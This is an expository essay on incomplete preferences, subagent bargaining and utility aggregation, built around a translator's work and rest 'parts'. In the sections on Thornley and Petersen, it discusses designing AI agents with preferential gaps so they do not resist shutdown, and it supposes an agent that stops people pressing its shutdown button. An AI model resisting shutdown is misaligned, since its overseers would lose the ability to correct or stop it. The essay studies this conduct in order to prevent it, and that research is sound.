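Whether preferences are strongly incomplete also depends on which states we list. If the translator's only options were working and resting, and each part vetoed a change, a utility function that ranked the two equally could represent her preferences. If we add a third option, resting with a cup of tea that both parts would enjoy, her preferences become strongly incomplete. Real minds have so many options that nearly any lasting disagreement between their parts will produce strong incompleteness among some of them.

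### Foresight and enforcement

Wentworth and Lorell admit that their subagents are oddly inconsistent about the future. The subagents look ahead when they sign the contract but then judge each swap as if no other would follow. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could happen if a designer, or evolution, had shaped a short-sighted agent in advance. Alternatively, each subagent could value a pizza partly for what it might later be exchanged for. Those values would change as time runs out and as the subagents learn which offers are likely, so the contract would have to specify a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

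Separate subagents need a contract even if they have foresight. Suppose the translator is dithering at seven o'clock. She could start work now, then either stop at nine to rest or work all evening. Dithering is worth 1 to each part, and splitting the evening is worth 3 to each. Working all evening is worth 5 to the work part and 0 to the rest part. A short-sighted rest part vetoes starting because it would get 0 from a full evening of work. A far-sighted rest part also vetoes starting, because it predicts that the work part, to keep its 5, will veto stopping at nine. She will split the evening only if the work part can bind itself at seven to let her stop.

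Without a binding contract, the parts face another prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a coin flip determines each day whether she begins the evening at her desk or on the sofa, and a neighbour then offers her a treat worth 0.2 to each part if she changes places. Each part averages 2.5 if both always use their vetoes and 2.7 if neither does. But when she begins at her desk, the work part gets 5 by vetoing the change and only 0.2 by allowing it.

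If one veto leads both parts to veto forever, the work part weighs a loss of 4.8 tonight against a gain of 0.2 on every later evening. With discount factor d, allowing the change is worthwhile only if 0.2d/(1 − d) ≥ 4.8, so d must be at least 0.96. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a discount factor of 1/2 was enough to sustain splitting. Small gains are therefore hard to secure by repetition alone. Subagents that can read each other's decision procedures might cooperate without a contract, but they aren't guaranteed to.

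Even if contracts are binding, the subagents must first agree on one. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents have the same beliefs about which offers will come. If David expected far more pepperoni than John did, there might be no probability acceptable to both, although they could then bet with each other instead. Wentworth and Lorell also leave open which contract the subagents will choose, and accept that bargaining may fail. One commenter pointed to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a result in economics which shows that two people with private information about what a trade is worth to them cannot always complete trades that would benefit both. Subagents that could exaggerate how much they dislike anchovy would have the same problem.

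Wentworth accepts that irreversible choices weaken the argument. The contract benefits both men only because there is some chance of each swap. If nobody could ever exchange anchovy for pepperoni, John would give up his veto and get nothing in return. The system could still add the missing preference, but it would be indifferent to doing so because it would never act on it.

### Avoiding dominated outcomes without a complete ranking

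Wentworth returned to the subject because of a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes that giving artificial agents incomplete preferences will keep them from resisting shutdown. If such preferences always led to dominated strategies, a capable agent would have a reason to get rid of them.

Thornley replies that the losses come from the veto rule, not from the missing preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he had argued that an agent can avoid every money pump aimed at incompleteness by following a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose John and David, as a pair, have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. They swap an anchovy pizza for a pepperoni one, and then someone offers them an anchovy pizza with a burnt crust in exchange. If they accepted any offer when they had no preference, they could end up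 with a worse version of the pizza they started with. Under Thornley's policy, they refuse the burnt pizza because they have already turned down a better anchovy one.

The policy depends only on past options, so it does not prevent the pair from missing a gain. Thornley adds foresight to prevent this, in what he calls the Caprice Rule. If the pair has mushroom and knows that it could swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni, keeping the mushroom is a worse plan than making both swaps, so the rule requires the pair to make at least the first swap. After that, the pair may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, since it has no preference between them. In other situations, it can still choose arbitrarily between anchovy and either of the other two.

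An agent that does not foresee the second swap may miss the pepperoni, but Thornley thinks this gives it no reason to change its preferences, because it does not know what it missed. He compares it to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. An agent that does foresee the swap can follow the Caprice Rule instead of changing its preferences. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might gain by completing a short-sighted agent's preferences, but in the traditional argument the agent itself sees that it should become an expected utility maximiser.

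The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that at the second choice the agent has no reason to follow the policy. None of the options available at that point is better than the burnt anchovy pizza, and the good anchovy pizza is gone. To rule out the burnt pizza, the agent has to let a lost option affect its choice between the remaining ones. Thornley wants to build agents, so for him it is enough that an agent can make a plan and keep to it. An agent with incomplete preferences can also keep to its plan without choosing an option it likes less, because it uses the plan only to decide between options it does not rank. Someone with cyclical preferences can avoid a money pump by keeping to a plan, but at some point she has to choose what she likes less.

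Wentworth's main objection is that agents rarely know which trades are coming. When John and David can swap mushroom for anchovy, they do not know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Wentworth thinks small decision trees with known branches make rules like Thornley's look better than they would be in the real world.

Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain prospect as a lottery. If there is an even chance of a later offer of pepperoni, swapping mushroom for anchovy now gives the pair a lottery over anchovy and pepperoni. If the pair prefers this lottery to mushroom, it should make the swap, and if it has no preference, neither choice is dominated. A commenter argued that it must make the swap anyway, since the lottery always yields something that is either better than mushroom or unranked against it. Thornley rejected this principle because it leads to cycles. Suppose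 someone has no preference between a career as a musician and one as an accountant, even if the pay in either changes by a dollar, and a coin toss determines what each option brings:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | musician | musician |
| Option 2 | musician, $1 less | accountant, $1 more |
| Option 3 | accountant | accountant |
| Option 4 | accountant, $1 less | musician, $1 more |

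Option 1 is better than option 2 if the coin lands heads, and the two are unranked if it lands tails, so the commenter's principle requires her to prefer option 1. For similar reasons, she must prefer option 2 to option 3, option 3 to option 4, and option 4 to option 1. These preferences form a cycle, so Thornley is right to reject the principle.

His reply does not defend the veto rule, though. In the pizza example with known probabilities, the randomised contract gives both men a higher expected utility than their vetoes do. A pair that compared whole plans, as Thornley recommends, would therefore reject always using vetoes. It would not need a contract to do so, because it decides as one agent.

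Real subagents may not be willing to follow Thornley's Caprice Rule. At seven o'clock the translator can plan to dither, to work all evening, or to work until nine and then rest. The rule excludes dithering, because stopping at nine is better for both parts, but it permits the other two plans. If she works all evening, the rest part gets 0, when it could have had 1 by vetoing the start. It would have reason to give up its veto only if the work part guaranteed that she would stop at nine, or at least gave it a good enough chance of that. The rule shows how an undivided agent can choose with incomplete preferences, but a committee would need an agreement before it could adopt the rule.

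### Petersen's theorems on planning

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalized the idea of planning with gaps in a set of theorems. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts one or passes up a sure gain when it could do otherwise. He proposes a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent may pick any plan still open to it that is not worse than another open plan and was not worse than any plan open at an earlier point.

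The theorems require only a weak form of consistency, which rules out any cycle in which the agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers one of them to the next. The agent's problem must fit a decision tree made up of choices, chance events and final outcomes, with any finite number of plans. The agent's preferences must stay the same as it moves through the tree, and Petersen assumes its beliefs are precise probabilities.

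Under these conditions, an agent that follows the rule is invulnerable if it makes a fresh plan at every step and the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. It is also invulnerable, even without that restriction on probabilities, if it works backwards from the end of the tree, predicting its later choices. The memory of earlier comparisons is essential, since Petersen shows that an agent working backwards can miss sure gains if it applies a similar rule without it.

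The agent might still come to behave as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. He argues that this does not happen when the agent knows its decision tree, including the probabilities. A mule that cannot compare hay with water might arbitrarily pick the hay and walk towards it. We can now predict that it will end up at the hay, but this does not show that it preferred the hay, because it might pick the water if it faced the same choice again.

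When the decision tree grows in ways the agent had not imagined, some trammelling can occur, because options the agent has passed up may rule out new ones. Petersen proves a limit on this for trees without chance events. He assumes that the options fall into classes, and that the agent can compare two options if and only if they are in the same class. However many choices the agent faces, it will still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

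The translator's four evenings meet this assumption if both parts hold vetoes. Splitting and dithering form one class, while working and resting each form their own. The theorem therefore leaves at least three evenings that she never has to rank against one another: splitting, working and resting. The pizzas do not meet the assumption, because the pair can compare sausage with both mushroom and anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy. Many real choices are like the pizzas, since two options that are hard to compare can both be clearly better than a disaster.

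Wentworth replied that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the start. The agent arbitrarily picks a plan, then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For shutdown, he cares about what the agent does, not about which other plans it would have been permitted to choose. An agent that picked a plan in which its shutdown button stays unpressed might stop people from pressing it.

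Petersen answered that the agent's preferences still affect what it would do in other choices. Suppose it chooses among mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy pizza, and will take pepperoni or anchovy but never mushroom. A utility function could fit this by valuing pepperoni and anchovy equally. If a slightly better anchovy pizza then replaces the mushroom, an agent with that utility function will always take the improved anchovy, but an agent with a preferential gap may still take pepperoni. So a single run of choices can look like utility maximisation even when the agent's wider pattern of choices does not.

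Wentworth proposed a test of whether a preference gap shows in behaviour. The agent should spend nothing on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed, but should still spend resources to improve what happens in either case. Petersen thought his results were reason for optimism, but he had not yet worked out how his rule would combine with the rest of Thornley's proposal. Another participant pointed to the trade from A to B and then to an improved A. An agent that foresees this sequence will take B first, even though it does not rank B against A. Similarly, an agent might allow its button to be pressed for a while, or prevent it, as a step towards something better. Petersen's theorems guarantee that the agent avoids dominated plans, but avoiding them can require it to switch between options it does not rank.

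### Whether an agent would keep its gaps

Wentworth noticed that in Thornley's examples the agent never prefers to keep its preferences incomplete and is at best indifferent to completing them. Thornley conceded the point and called it a "serious limitation". An agent that prefers x to y has a reason not to let anyone reverse that preference, because it would then choose y. If it has no preference between them and acquires one for x, it will choose x, which is no worse than y by its current preferences. It therefore has no obvious reason to keep its preferences incomplete.

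One possible reason is that filling the gap could affect other choices. Someone who hopes to have a child may have no preference between two futures with different children. If she made herself permanently indifferent between them, then after having one child, she would replace that child with the other for a penny. She can object to this now, before either child exists. The philosopher Tim Williamson has argued more generally that agents with gaps will often prefer to keep them, because filling them leads to choices that look bad by the agent's current preferences. Thornley was not persuaded by the short version of the argument and had not yet read the full one. We could also say that the woman cares about whether a child is ever replaced, which is a preference between ways of reaching an outcome.

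Thornley also considered training agents to value keeping their preferences as they are. He and his colleagues have since developed a way to train agents to have preferential gaps. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between futures that last equally long before shutdown. When futures differ in length, the agents lack a preference, which here means that they choose at random. In training, an agent earns less reward if it keeps choosing futures of the same length, and it cannot see which lengths it chose before. Thornley and his colleagues found that simple agents can learn this pattern of choices, but that is little evidence about whether a more capable agent, able to alter its own preferences, would keep it.

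These agents also behave differently from a committee with vetoes, though both count as having no preference between the desk and the sofa. The committee would leave the translator wherever she already was, which protects both of her parts. One of Thornley's agents in her position would choose between the two at random, and so would override one of her parts whenever it moved her.

Wentworth and Lorell have shown that a committee that judges every offer separately has an incentive to give up some vetoes, provided that its members can make binding agreements and expect the relevant offers to arise. Thornley and Petersen have shown that an agent that plans as a whole has no such incentive. It may complete its preferences, but it can avoid dominated plans without doing so. The general claim that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy is therefore too strong.

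Subagents can also have an incentive to sign a contract without having an incentive to rank every option. Both of the translator's parts gain if the work part promises at seven o'clock to let her stop at nine. They can keep that promise every evening without deciding whether a whole evening of work is better than a whole evening of rest.

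## Adding up the subagents' utilities

If the translator's parts signed a contract that ranked every evening, and every gamble between evenings, she could have a single utility function. The parts would have little freedom in choosing it. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that it must be a weighted sum of their own utilities. He was writing about the members of a society, but his theorem applies to any group that meets three conditions:

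- Every subagent is VNM-rational.
- The whole is VNM-rational over the same lotteries.
- The Pareto condition holds, so if every subagent prefers one option to another, the whole does too.

Let u₁ be the work part's utility, u₂ the rest part's, and V the utility of the whole. Then there are weights a₁ and a₂, neither of them negative, and a constant b such that

V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b.

For a mind with more parts, the sum has one term for each part. Only the ratio of the weights affects her choices, so we can drop b and write V = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂, with w between 0 and 1.

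### Why the utilities must add

Under Harsanyi's own version of the Pareto condition, if every part is indifferent between two options, so is the whole. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on how an AI should combine people's preferences, derives this from the condition about strict preference, provided that there is at least one pair of options where all the parts prefer the same one. The translator's parts meet this requirement because both prefer splitting the evening to dithering.

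Suppose both parts are indifferent between lotteries A and B, and suppose we mix A with a small chance of splitting and B with the same small chance of dithering. Both parts prefer the first mixture, so the whole does too. This is true however small the chance is, so by continuity the whole cannot prefer B to A. By the same argument with A and B swapped, it cannot prefer A to B either, so it is indifferent. Similar reasoning shows that if both parts find A at least as good as B, the whole does too.

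The whole is therefore indifferent between any two lotteries that give the parts the same pair of expected utilities. Its utility depends only on that pair, so V = F(u₁, u₂) for some function F. Now let A give the parts the pair x and B the pair y. A lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise gives them px + (1 − p)y, because each part's expected utility is linear in the probabilities. The whole's expected utility is linear too, so

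F(px + (1 − p)y) = pF(x) + (1 − p)F(y).

A function with this property has the form a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b. The weights a₁ and a₂ can be chosen to be nonnegative, because if one option is at least as good as another for both parts, the whole never ranks it lower.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, report that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which led later economists to produce several others. Their own proof looks for pairs of lotteries that leave every part indifferent. The translator's four evenings contain such a pair. A coin toss between working and resting gives each part 2.5, and so does a lottery with a 3/4 chance of splitting and a 1/4 chance of dithering. The whole must be indifferent between them, so

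½V(work) + ½V(rest) = ¾V(split) + ¼V(dither).

If the whole gives splitting 3 and dithering 1, its utilities for working and resting must therefore add up to 5.

Suppose instead that the translator dislikes lopsided evenings and assigns working and resting a utility of only 1.5 each. She would then value the coin toss at 1.5 and an even gamble between splitting and dithering at 2, so she would choose the gamble. But the gamble gives each part an expected utility of 2, while the coin toss would give each 2.5. Adding a concern for equality to the utility of the whole leads her to choose an option that both parts like less.

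If the whole violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. Suppose that whenever every part finds one option at least as good as another, the whole's utility for the first is at most ε lower than for the second. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that the whole's utility function is then within ε/2 of some weighted sum. For the translator who dislikes lopsided evenings, ε is 1. The closest weighted sum gives splitting 2.5, working and resting 2 each, and dithering 0.5. Each of these values differs from her own utility by 0.5, which is a large error because her best and worst evenings are only 2 units apart.

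The Pareto condition allows a weight of zero, so a mind whose work part decides everything still satisfies the theorem. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato gives a stronger condition that excludes this. If some part prefers one option to another and no part has the opposite preference, the whole must prefer the first option. Every weight is then positive. The ratios between the weights are unique if, for each part, there are two lotteries between which only that part has a preference.

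### The prisoner's dilemma under different weights

If the work part has weight w, the whole's utility is 3 for splitting, 5w for working, 5(1 − w) for resting and 1 for dithering. Splitting ranks first when 5w and 5(1 − w) are both below 3, which means w is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Working | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Resting | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
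| Dithering | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.7 the translator works every evening. In the game, her work part always defects and her rest part always cooperates. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms, and nobody could exploit them to trade her into a sure loss. But the rest part gets 0, less than the 1 it would get if the two parts fought. She is self-aligned on the Pareto reading, but not in the moderate sense if she has to get off the sofa to start work.

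Unlike a committee with vetoes, the weighted sum ranks all six pairs of evenings, and the ranking does not depend on where she begins. But her best plan changes abruptly as w rises, from splitting every evening at w = 0.59 to working every evening at 0.61. At exactly 0.6, she is indifferent between splitting, working and any mixture of the two. A bargain such as working three evenings in eight and splitting the other five is therefore among her best plans only at w = 0.6.

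### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose we multiply all the rest part's utilities by ten, so that resting is worth 50 to it and splitting 30. Its preferences stay the same, but an equal-weight sum now gives resting 50 and splitting 33. Equal weights on the new scale are equivalent to w = 1/11 on the old one, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to compare the two scales.

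The theorem also starts from one fixed set of preferences. Amartya Sen objected that a real defence of adding up utilities would need weights that stay the same whatever the utilities are. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered by considering rules that assign an ordering to every possible set of utility functions. He required that the comparison between two options depend only on the individuals' utilities for those two. Together with Harsanyi's conditions, this yields a single set of weights for all cases. But Mongin's rule takes utility numbers as its input, so someone must still choose the scale for each part's utilities.

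According to Nebel, John Broome holds that judging that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another is already judging that it is the greater benefit. If we apply this to the translator, she doesn't need to measure her two parts' benefits before weighing them. She sets the weights by deciding that an hour of work tonight matters more than an hour of rest. This works if she can make such judgements as a whole person, but not if her judgement is only the outcome of the parts' struggle.

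#### Equalising ranges

One mechanical method, which economists call relative utilitarianism, is to rescale each part's utilities so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, and then add them. Both of the translator's parts have utilities running from 0 to 5, so they get equal weight. Splitting comes first with a total of 1.2, while working and resting each total 1.

Peitler and Schlag derive the method by relaxing Arrow's conditions. They require the whole to be VNM-rational, to respect the stronger Pareto condition and to treat all the parts alike, but they let its comparison of two options depend on limited information about other options. Each range covers only the options now available in one version of their rule, and every option that could arise in the other.

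In either version, an option that nobody wants can change the result. Arrow noted this weakness in 1951, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024). Suppose the translator could also work through the night. This would be worth 0 to the work part, because she would write nonsense, and −10 to the rest part. Both parts would rather dither, but the new option widens the rest part's range from 5 to 15. Each unit of its utility therefore counts for a third as much, and w rises to 0.75, so she now works every evening.

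Peitler and Schlag also apply the method to a person's successive selves. Suppose she divides a treat into a share c₁ for today and a share c₂ for tomorrow. Today's self values tomorrow's share at half of today's, and tomorrow's self does not care about the past, so their utilities are c₁ + 0.5c₂ and c₂. Both have a range of 1, so the sum is c₁ + 1.5c₂ and she should save the whole treat. Tomorrow's share appears in both utilities because today's self looks forward to it, while today's share appears in only one because tomorrow's self gets nothing from memories. Peitler and Schlag adopt this indifference to the past as a benchmark and leave open whether it is plausible.

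#### Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash's method, published in 1950, starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side would get if they failed to agree. It picks the option that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that point. Nash derived it from four requirements: the outcome is Pareto-optimal, it treats the sides alike if their positions are symmetrical, it does not depend on the utility scales, and it stays the same if options that were not chosen are removed.

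If the translator's parts fail to agree, both defect and she dithers, so the disagreement point is (1, 1). Splitting the evening gives each part a gain of 2, and the product of the gains is 4. Working all evening and resting all evening each leave one part worse off than dithering, so neither is acceptable as a sure outcome. If she works all evening with probability t and splits it otherwise, the gains are 2 + 2t and 2 − 3t. Their product is 4 − 2t − 6t², which is less than 4 for any positive t. Adding a chance of resting all evening also lowers the product, so Nash's solution is to split every evening.

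The chosen point also maximises a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, in which each part's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its own gain. This is because, near that point, a small change in one part's utility changes the product in proportion to the other part's gain. Both gains are 2 here, so w is 0.5. If we multiplied the rest part's utilities by ten, its gain would be ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, and she would still split the evening.

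However, the weights reflect how well each part can withstand a conflict as well as what it wants. Suppose dithering at the desk were worth 2 to the work part instead of 1. The product is then largest when t is 1/12, so she works one evening in twelve and splits the others, and the implied w is 0.6. The work part gains from this bargain only because a conflict would now be less bad for it.

#### Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution

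Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975. It is the Pareto-optimal point at which both sides get the same fraction of the most they could each gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. In the translator's game, a 2/3 chance of working and a 1/3 chance of splitting gives the work part 4.33 and leaves the rest part at 1. Each part could therefore gain at most 3.33. Splitting gives each of them 60 per cent of that, so splitting is the solution here too.

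All three methods agree because the game is symmetrical. To see them differ, suppose the translator has three and a half hours to divide as she likes, and rests for a share a of the time. The work part's utility is 1 − a. The rest part's is a^(2/5), so the first minutes of rest matter most to it. Both get 0 if they fail to agree. Peitler and Schlag use these two functions to compare the methods, and they give the following results here:

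| | Time for rest | Work part's utility | Rest part's utility | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 46 minutes | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Nash | 60 minutes | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 73 minutes | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Equalising ranges gives each minute to whichever part gains more from it on the adjusted scales, however unequal the totals become. Kalai and Smorodinsky's method equalises the totals, and Nash's gives a result between the two. The idea of a coherent mind gives no reason to prefer any one of these methods.

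But a mind that applied Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's method separately to each choice would not always be VNM-rational. Suppose the translator could not split her evenings. Both methods would select a coin toss between working and resting over either one outright. A VNM-rational whole cannot strictly prefer the toss to both, because the toss's utility is the average of theirs. Peitler and Schlag use a case like this to prove that neither method always selects the top option in a VNM-rational ordering. The parts could still use either method once, to choose weights that they then keep. With equal weights, working, resting and the toss would tie, and she could toss the coin to break the tie.

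### Subagents that exaggerate

These methods require information about how strongly each part feels, which gives the parts a reason to mislead. Inside a mind, a part could report this through any signal of urgency that affects the decision, such as how tired the translator feels.

With a plain sum, the rest part can secure the outcome it prefers by multiplying its reported utilities by ten. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that equalising ranges prevents this. In the prisoner's dilemma, it also prevents the parts from gaining by any other lie, provided that a coin toss breaks ties. If the work part is honest, working scores at least 1 and resting at most 1, so the rest part can at best force a tie by lying. The coin toss would then give the rest part 2.5 on average, compared with 3 if it had been honest.

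When the translator can divide her evening freely, a part can get more time by lying about its utility. The rest part's true utility is a^0.4. If it claims a^0.9 instead, exaggerating how much the later minutes matter, equalising ranges gives it 73 minutes instead of 46. Under Nash's method, it can claim that every minute matters equally and get 105 minutes instead of 60. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this problem for a single good. If neither side can claim that each additional amount matters more than the last, each does best by claiming that they all matter equally, whatever the other side claims. The two sides then split the good in half, so the translator would rest for 105 minutes however little her rest part cared about the second hour.

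A rule is strategy-proof if no part can ever raise its expected utility by lying about its preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, with at least three options, every strategy-proof and Pareto-optimal rule that does not use chance is a dictatorship (*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, 2015). In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. If the parts have strict rankings, the only strategy-proof rules that never pick a Pareto-inferior option choose a part at random, with fixed probabilities, and give it its favourite option.

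Under such a rule, the translator would work half her evenings and rest the other half. Her parts would have no reason to lie, but each would average 2.5 instead of the 3 it gets from splitting. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) identifies this failure to find good compromises as a general defect of random dictatorship.

A more promising remedy relies on the parts knowing each other's preferences. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) designed a game in which each player proposes an option and claims how good it is for each player, on a scale from 0 for disagreement to 1 for that player's best option. If the proposals match, the players get that option. If two players make different proposals, each player in turn can accept or reject the one with the higher total of claims. A player who rejects it has a chance, equal to the value claimed for that player, of choosing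 any option, and otherwise everyone gets the disagreement outcome.

Suppose the translator's parts play this game, and the only options and gambles allowed are those that neither part ranks below dithering. Splitting is worth 0.6 to each part, so an honest proposal to split has a total of 1.2. The rest part would prefer a gamble that is worth 1 to it and 0 to the work part. To beat 1.2, it must exaggerate, perhaps by claiming that the gamble is worth 0.3 to the work part. But the work part would then reject the gamble, since a 0.3 chance of its best option is better than 0. The rest part would get nothing, when it could have had 0.6 from splitting.

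Peitler proved that the game's equilibria lead to the options with the highest equal-range sum among those every player prefers to disagreement. The players must know each other's utilities, but no arbitrator needs to know them. The game may therefore suit subagents that can read each other's utilities. If they cannot, they do not know which claims to reject, and a mind that relies on their signals may give the most to whichever subagent exaggerates best.

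### Coherence despite conflict

The translator's parts disagree about five of the six pairs of evenings, but every choice of w gives her a complete ranking that satisfies the four axioms. A weighted sum of utility functions is itself a utility function, so this works for any conflict between VNM-rational parts, even if they want exactly opposite things. If u₂ = −u₁, the sum is (2w − 1)u₁, so the whole agrees with whichever part has more weight, and is indifferent between all options if the weights are equal.

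Conflict as such therefore does not prevent a mind from having a coherent overall ordering. Harsanyi's result does, however, rest on three premises that a divided mind may not meet:

- *Common probabilities.* The parts and the whole must agree on how likely each outcome is. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain, Harsanyi's theorems do not extend to cases where the probabilities are themselves a matter of judgement.
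- *Fixed weights.* If w is 0.7 when the translator is on the sofa and 0.3 when she is at her desk, she will pay to start work and then pay to stop. She has a utility function at each moment, but no single one fits the whole evening.
- *Independence for the whole.* The proof requires the whole's utility to be linear in probability. A translator who strictly prefers tossing a coin to favouring either part outright violates this premise, even if both of her parts satisfy every axiom.

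## Subagents with different beliefs or different patience

Suppose the translator's work part thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9, while her rest part thinks it is 0.1. They consider a bet in which the loser gives the winner some of tomorrow evening. The work part wins if it rains, and the rest part wins if it stays dry. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, so each part expects to gain 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 1 = 0.8. Both want the bet, even though their gains and losses add up to zero whatever the weather.

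Suppose she averages her parts' beliefs, which makes the probability of rain 0.5, and adds their utilities with equal weights. The bet is then worth 0 to her, the same as no bet. Both of her parts want the bet but she is indifferent to it, which violates the Pareto condition.

With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, she turns down a plan that both parts prefer. Suppose she could work all evening if it rains and rest all evening if it stays dry. Each part expects 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 from this plan and 3 from splitting the evening. But the whole values the plan at 2.5 and splitting at 3, so she splits the evening.

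### Why one subagent has to rule

Choosing different weights and probabilities does not solve the problem. Suppose the whole satisfies Savage's theory and gives rain a probability of q. She chooses among plans that specify one evening for rain and another for dry weather, and she can also toss coins to choose between plans. The reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the parts' expected utilities, even though the parts use different probabilities. The whole's expected utility must therefore be a₁E₁ + a₂E₂ plus a constant, where E₁ and E₂ are the parts' expected utilities and neither weight is negative.

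If a plan specifies evening X for rain, X contributes

0.9a₁u₁(X) + 0.1a₂u₂(X)

to this sum. But a whole that satisfies Savage's theory has a single utility function for evenings, whatever the weather. Plans that specify the same evening for rain and for dry weather show that this function must be a₁u₁ + a₂u₂. X must therefore contribute

q · (a₁u₁(X) + a₂u₂(X)).

The two expressions match for every evening only if 0.9a₁ = q·a₁ and 0.1a₂ = q·a₂. If a₁ is positive, q must be 0.9, and if a₂ is positive, q must be 0.1. Since q can't be both, one of the weights must be zero, and the part with the positive weight supplies both the whole's utility function and its probabilities.

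Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a result of this kind for two agents in 1989. According to *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions*, they worked with "horse lotteries", which are acts that yield a lottery in each state. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a two-agent version that applies when the agents have different probabilities and their utility functions are neither equivalent nor exactly opposed. If the whole satisfies subjective expected utility theory and prefers whatever both agents prefer, its preferences must be identical to those of one agent.

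Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved similar results for larger groups within Savage's own framework. The conditions separate values from beliefs:

- If no part's probability function is a weighted combination of the others', the whole must adopt one part's utility function.
- If for each part there are two lotteries between which only that part has a preference, the whole must adopt one part's probabilities.
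- If both conditions hold, the whole must take its utilities and its probabilities from the same part.

The stronger Pareto condition requires the whole to prefer an option if some part prefers it and no part objects. This rules out even letting one part rule. Suppose the ruling part is indifferent between two options, another part prefers one of them, and no part objects. The whole would have to be indifferent because the ruling part is, but the condition would require it to have a preference.

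These conditions leave some exceptions. If the parts agree about all probabilities, Harsanyi's weighted sum works. If they want the same things and disagree only about the facts, the whole can average their probabilities. If they want exactly opposite things, a whole with the work part's utilities and a 0.95 probability of rain would respect every preference they share. But this is hardly a compromise, because the whole would have the work part's values and an even more extreme forecast than the work part's.

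The whole could also keep the Pareto condition if the value of an evening could depend on the weather. With equal weights, she would count the work part nine times as heavily as the rest part in rain, and the reverse in dry weather. Savage's axioms exclude this. Mongin shows that dropping Savage's restriction removes the impossibility, but a person's preferences then no longer determine her probabilities. If she cares more about plans for rainy evenings, she may think rain is likely, or she may think that what she does matters more when it rains. Some theories let values depend on the state and still identify probabilities, but Mongin found that versions of the impossibility return in those theories. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* also shows that compromises between two agents exist only under very restrictive conditions.

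### Spurious unanimity

Perhaps the whole should not have to accept the bet. In the 1990s Mongin introduced the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people prefer the same option only because their disagreements about values and about facts cancel out. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85 per cent sure he will win, so both want to fight. But their utilities sum to −4 whoever wins, so at least one of them would refuse if they agreed on each man's chance of winning.

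Gilboa and colleagues respond by restricting the Pareto condition to lotteries, their term for options whose outcomes depend only on events to which all the parts assign the same probabilities. If all the parts are indifferent between two lotteries, the whole must be too. This restricted condition holds if and only if the whole's utility function is a linear combination of the parts' utility functions and its probability function is a linear combination of theirs. The condition does not apply to the translator's bet on rain, because her parts disagree about the chance of rain, so she can average their forecasts and decline the bet.

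Surprisingly, a condition about uncontroversial options restricts the whole's beliefs. Suppose every part gives some event a probability of 1/2. Each part is then indifferent between a bet that gives a good outcome if the event happens and a bad one if it doesn't, and a bet that does the reverse. The whole must also be indifferent, so it must give the event a probability of 1/2. Gilboa and colleagues extend this to all events by assuming that every event can be divided into less probable ones. The theorem allows one part to have all the weight, but further conditions can rule this out.

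A later proposal, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), is less cautious about disagreement. It counts a unanimous preference if some single belief would lead everyone to that preference, even if nobody holds that belief. In their example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry, who is willing to take risks, thinks the chance is 30 per cent and offers to put up the money for half the profit. Both would accept the deal under any of a range of shared beliefs about the odds, because its purpose is to transfer risk.

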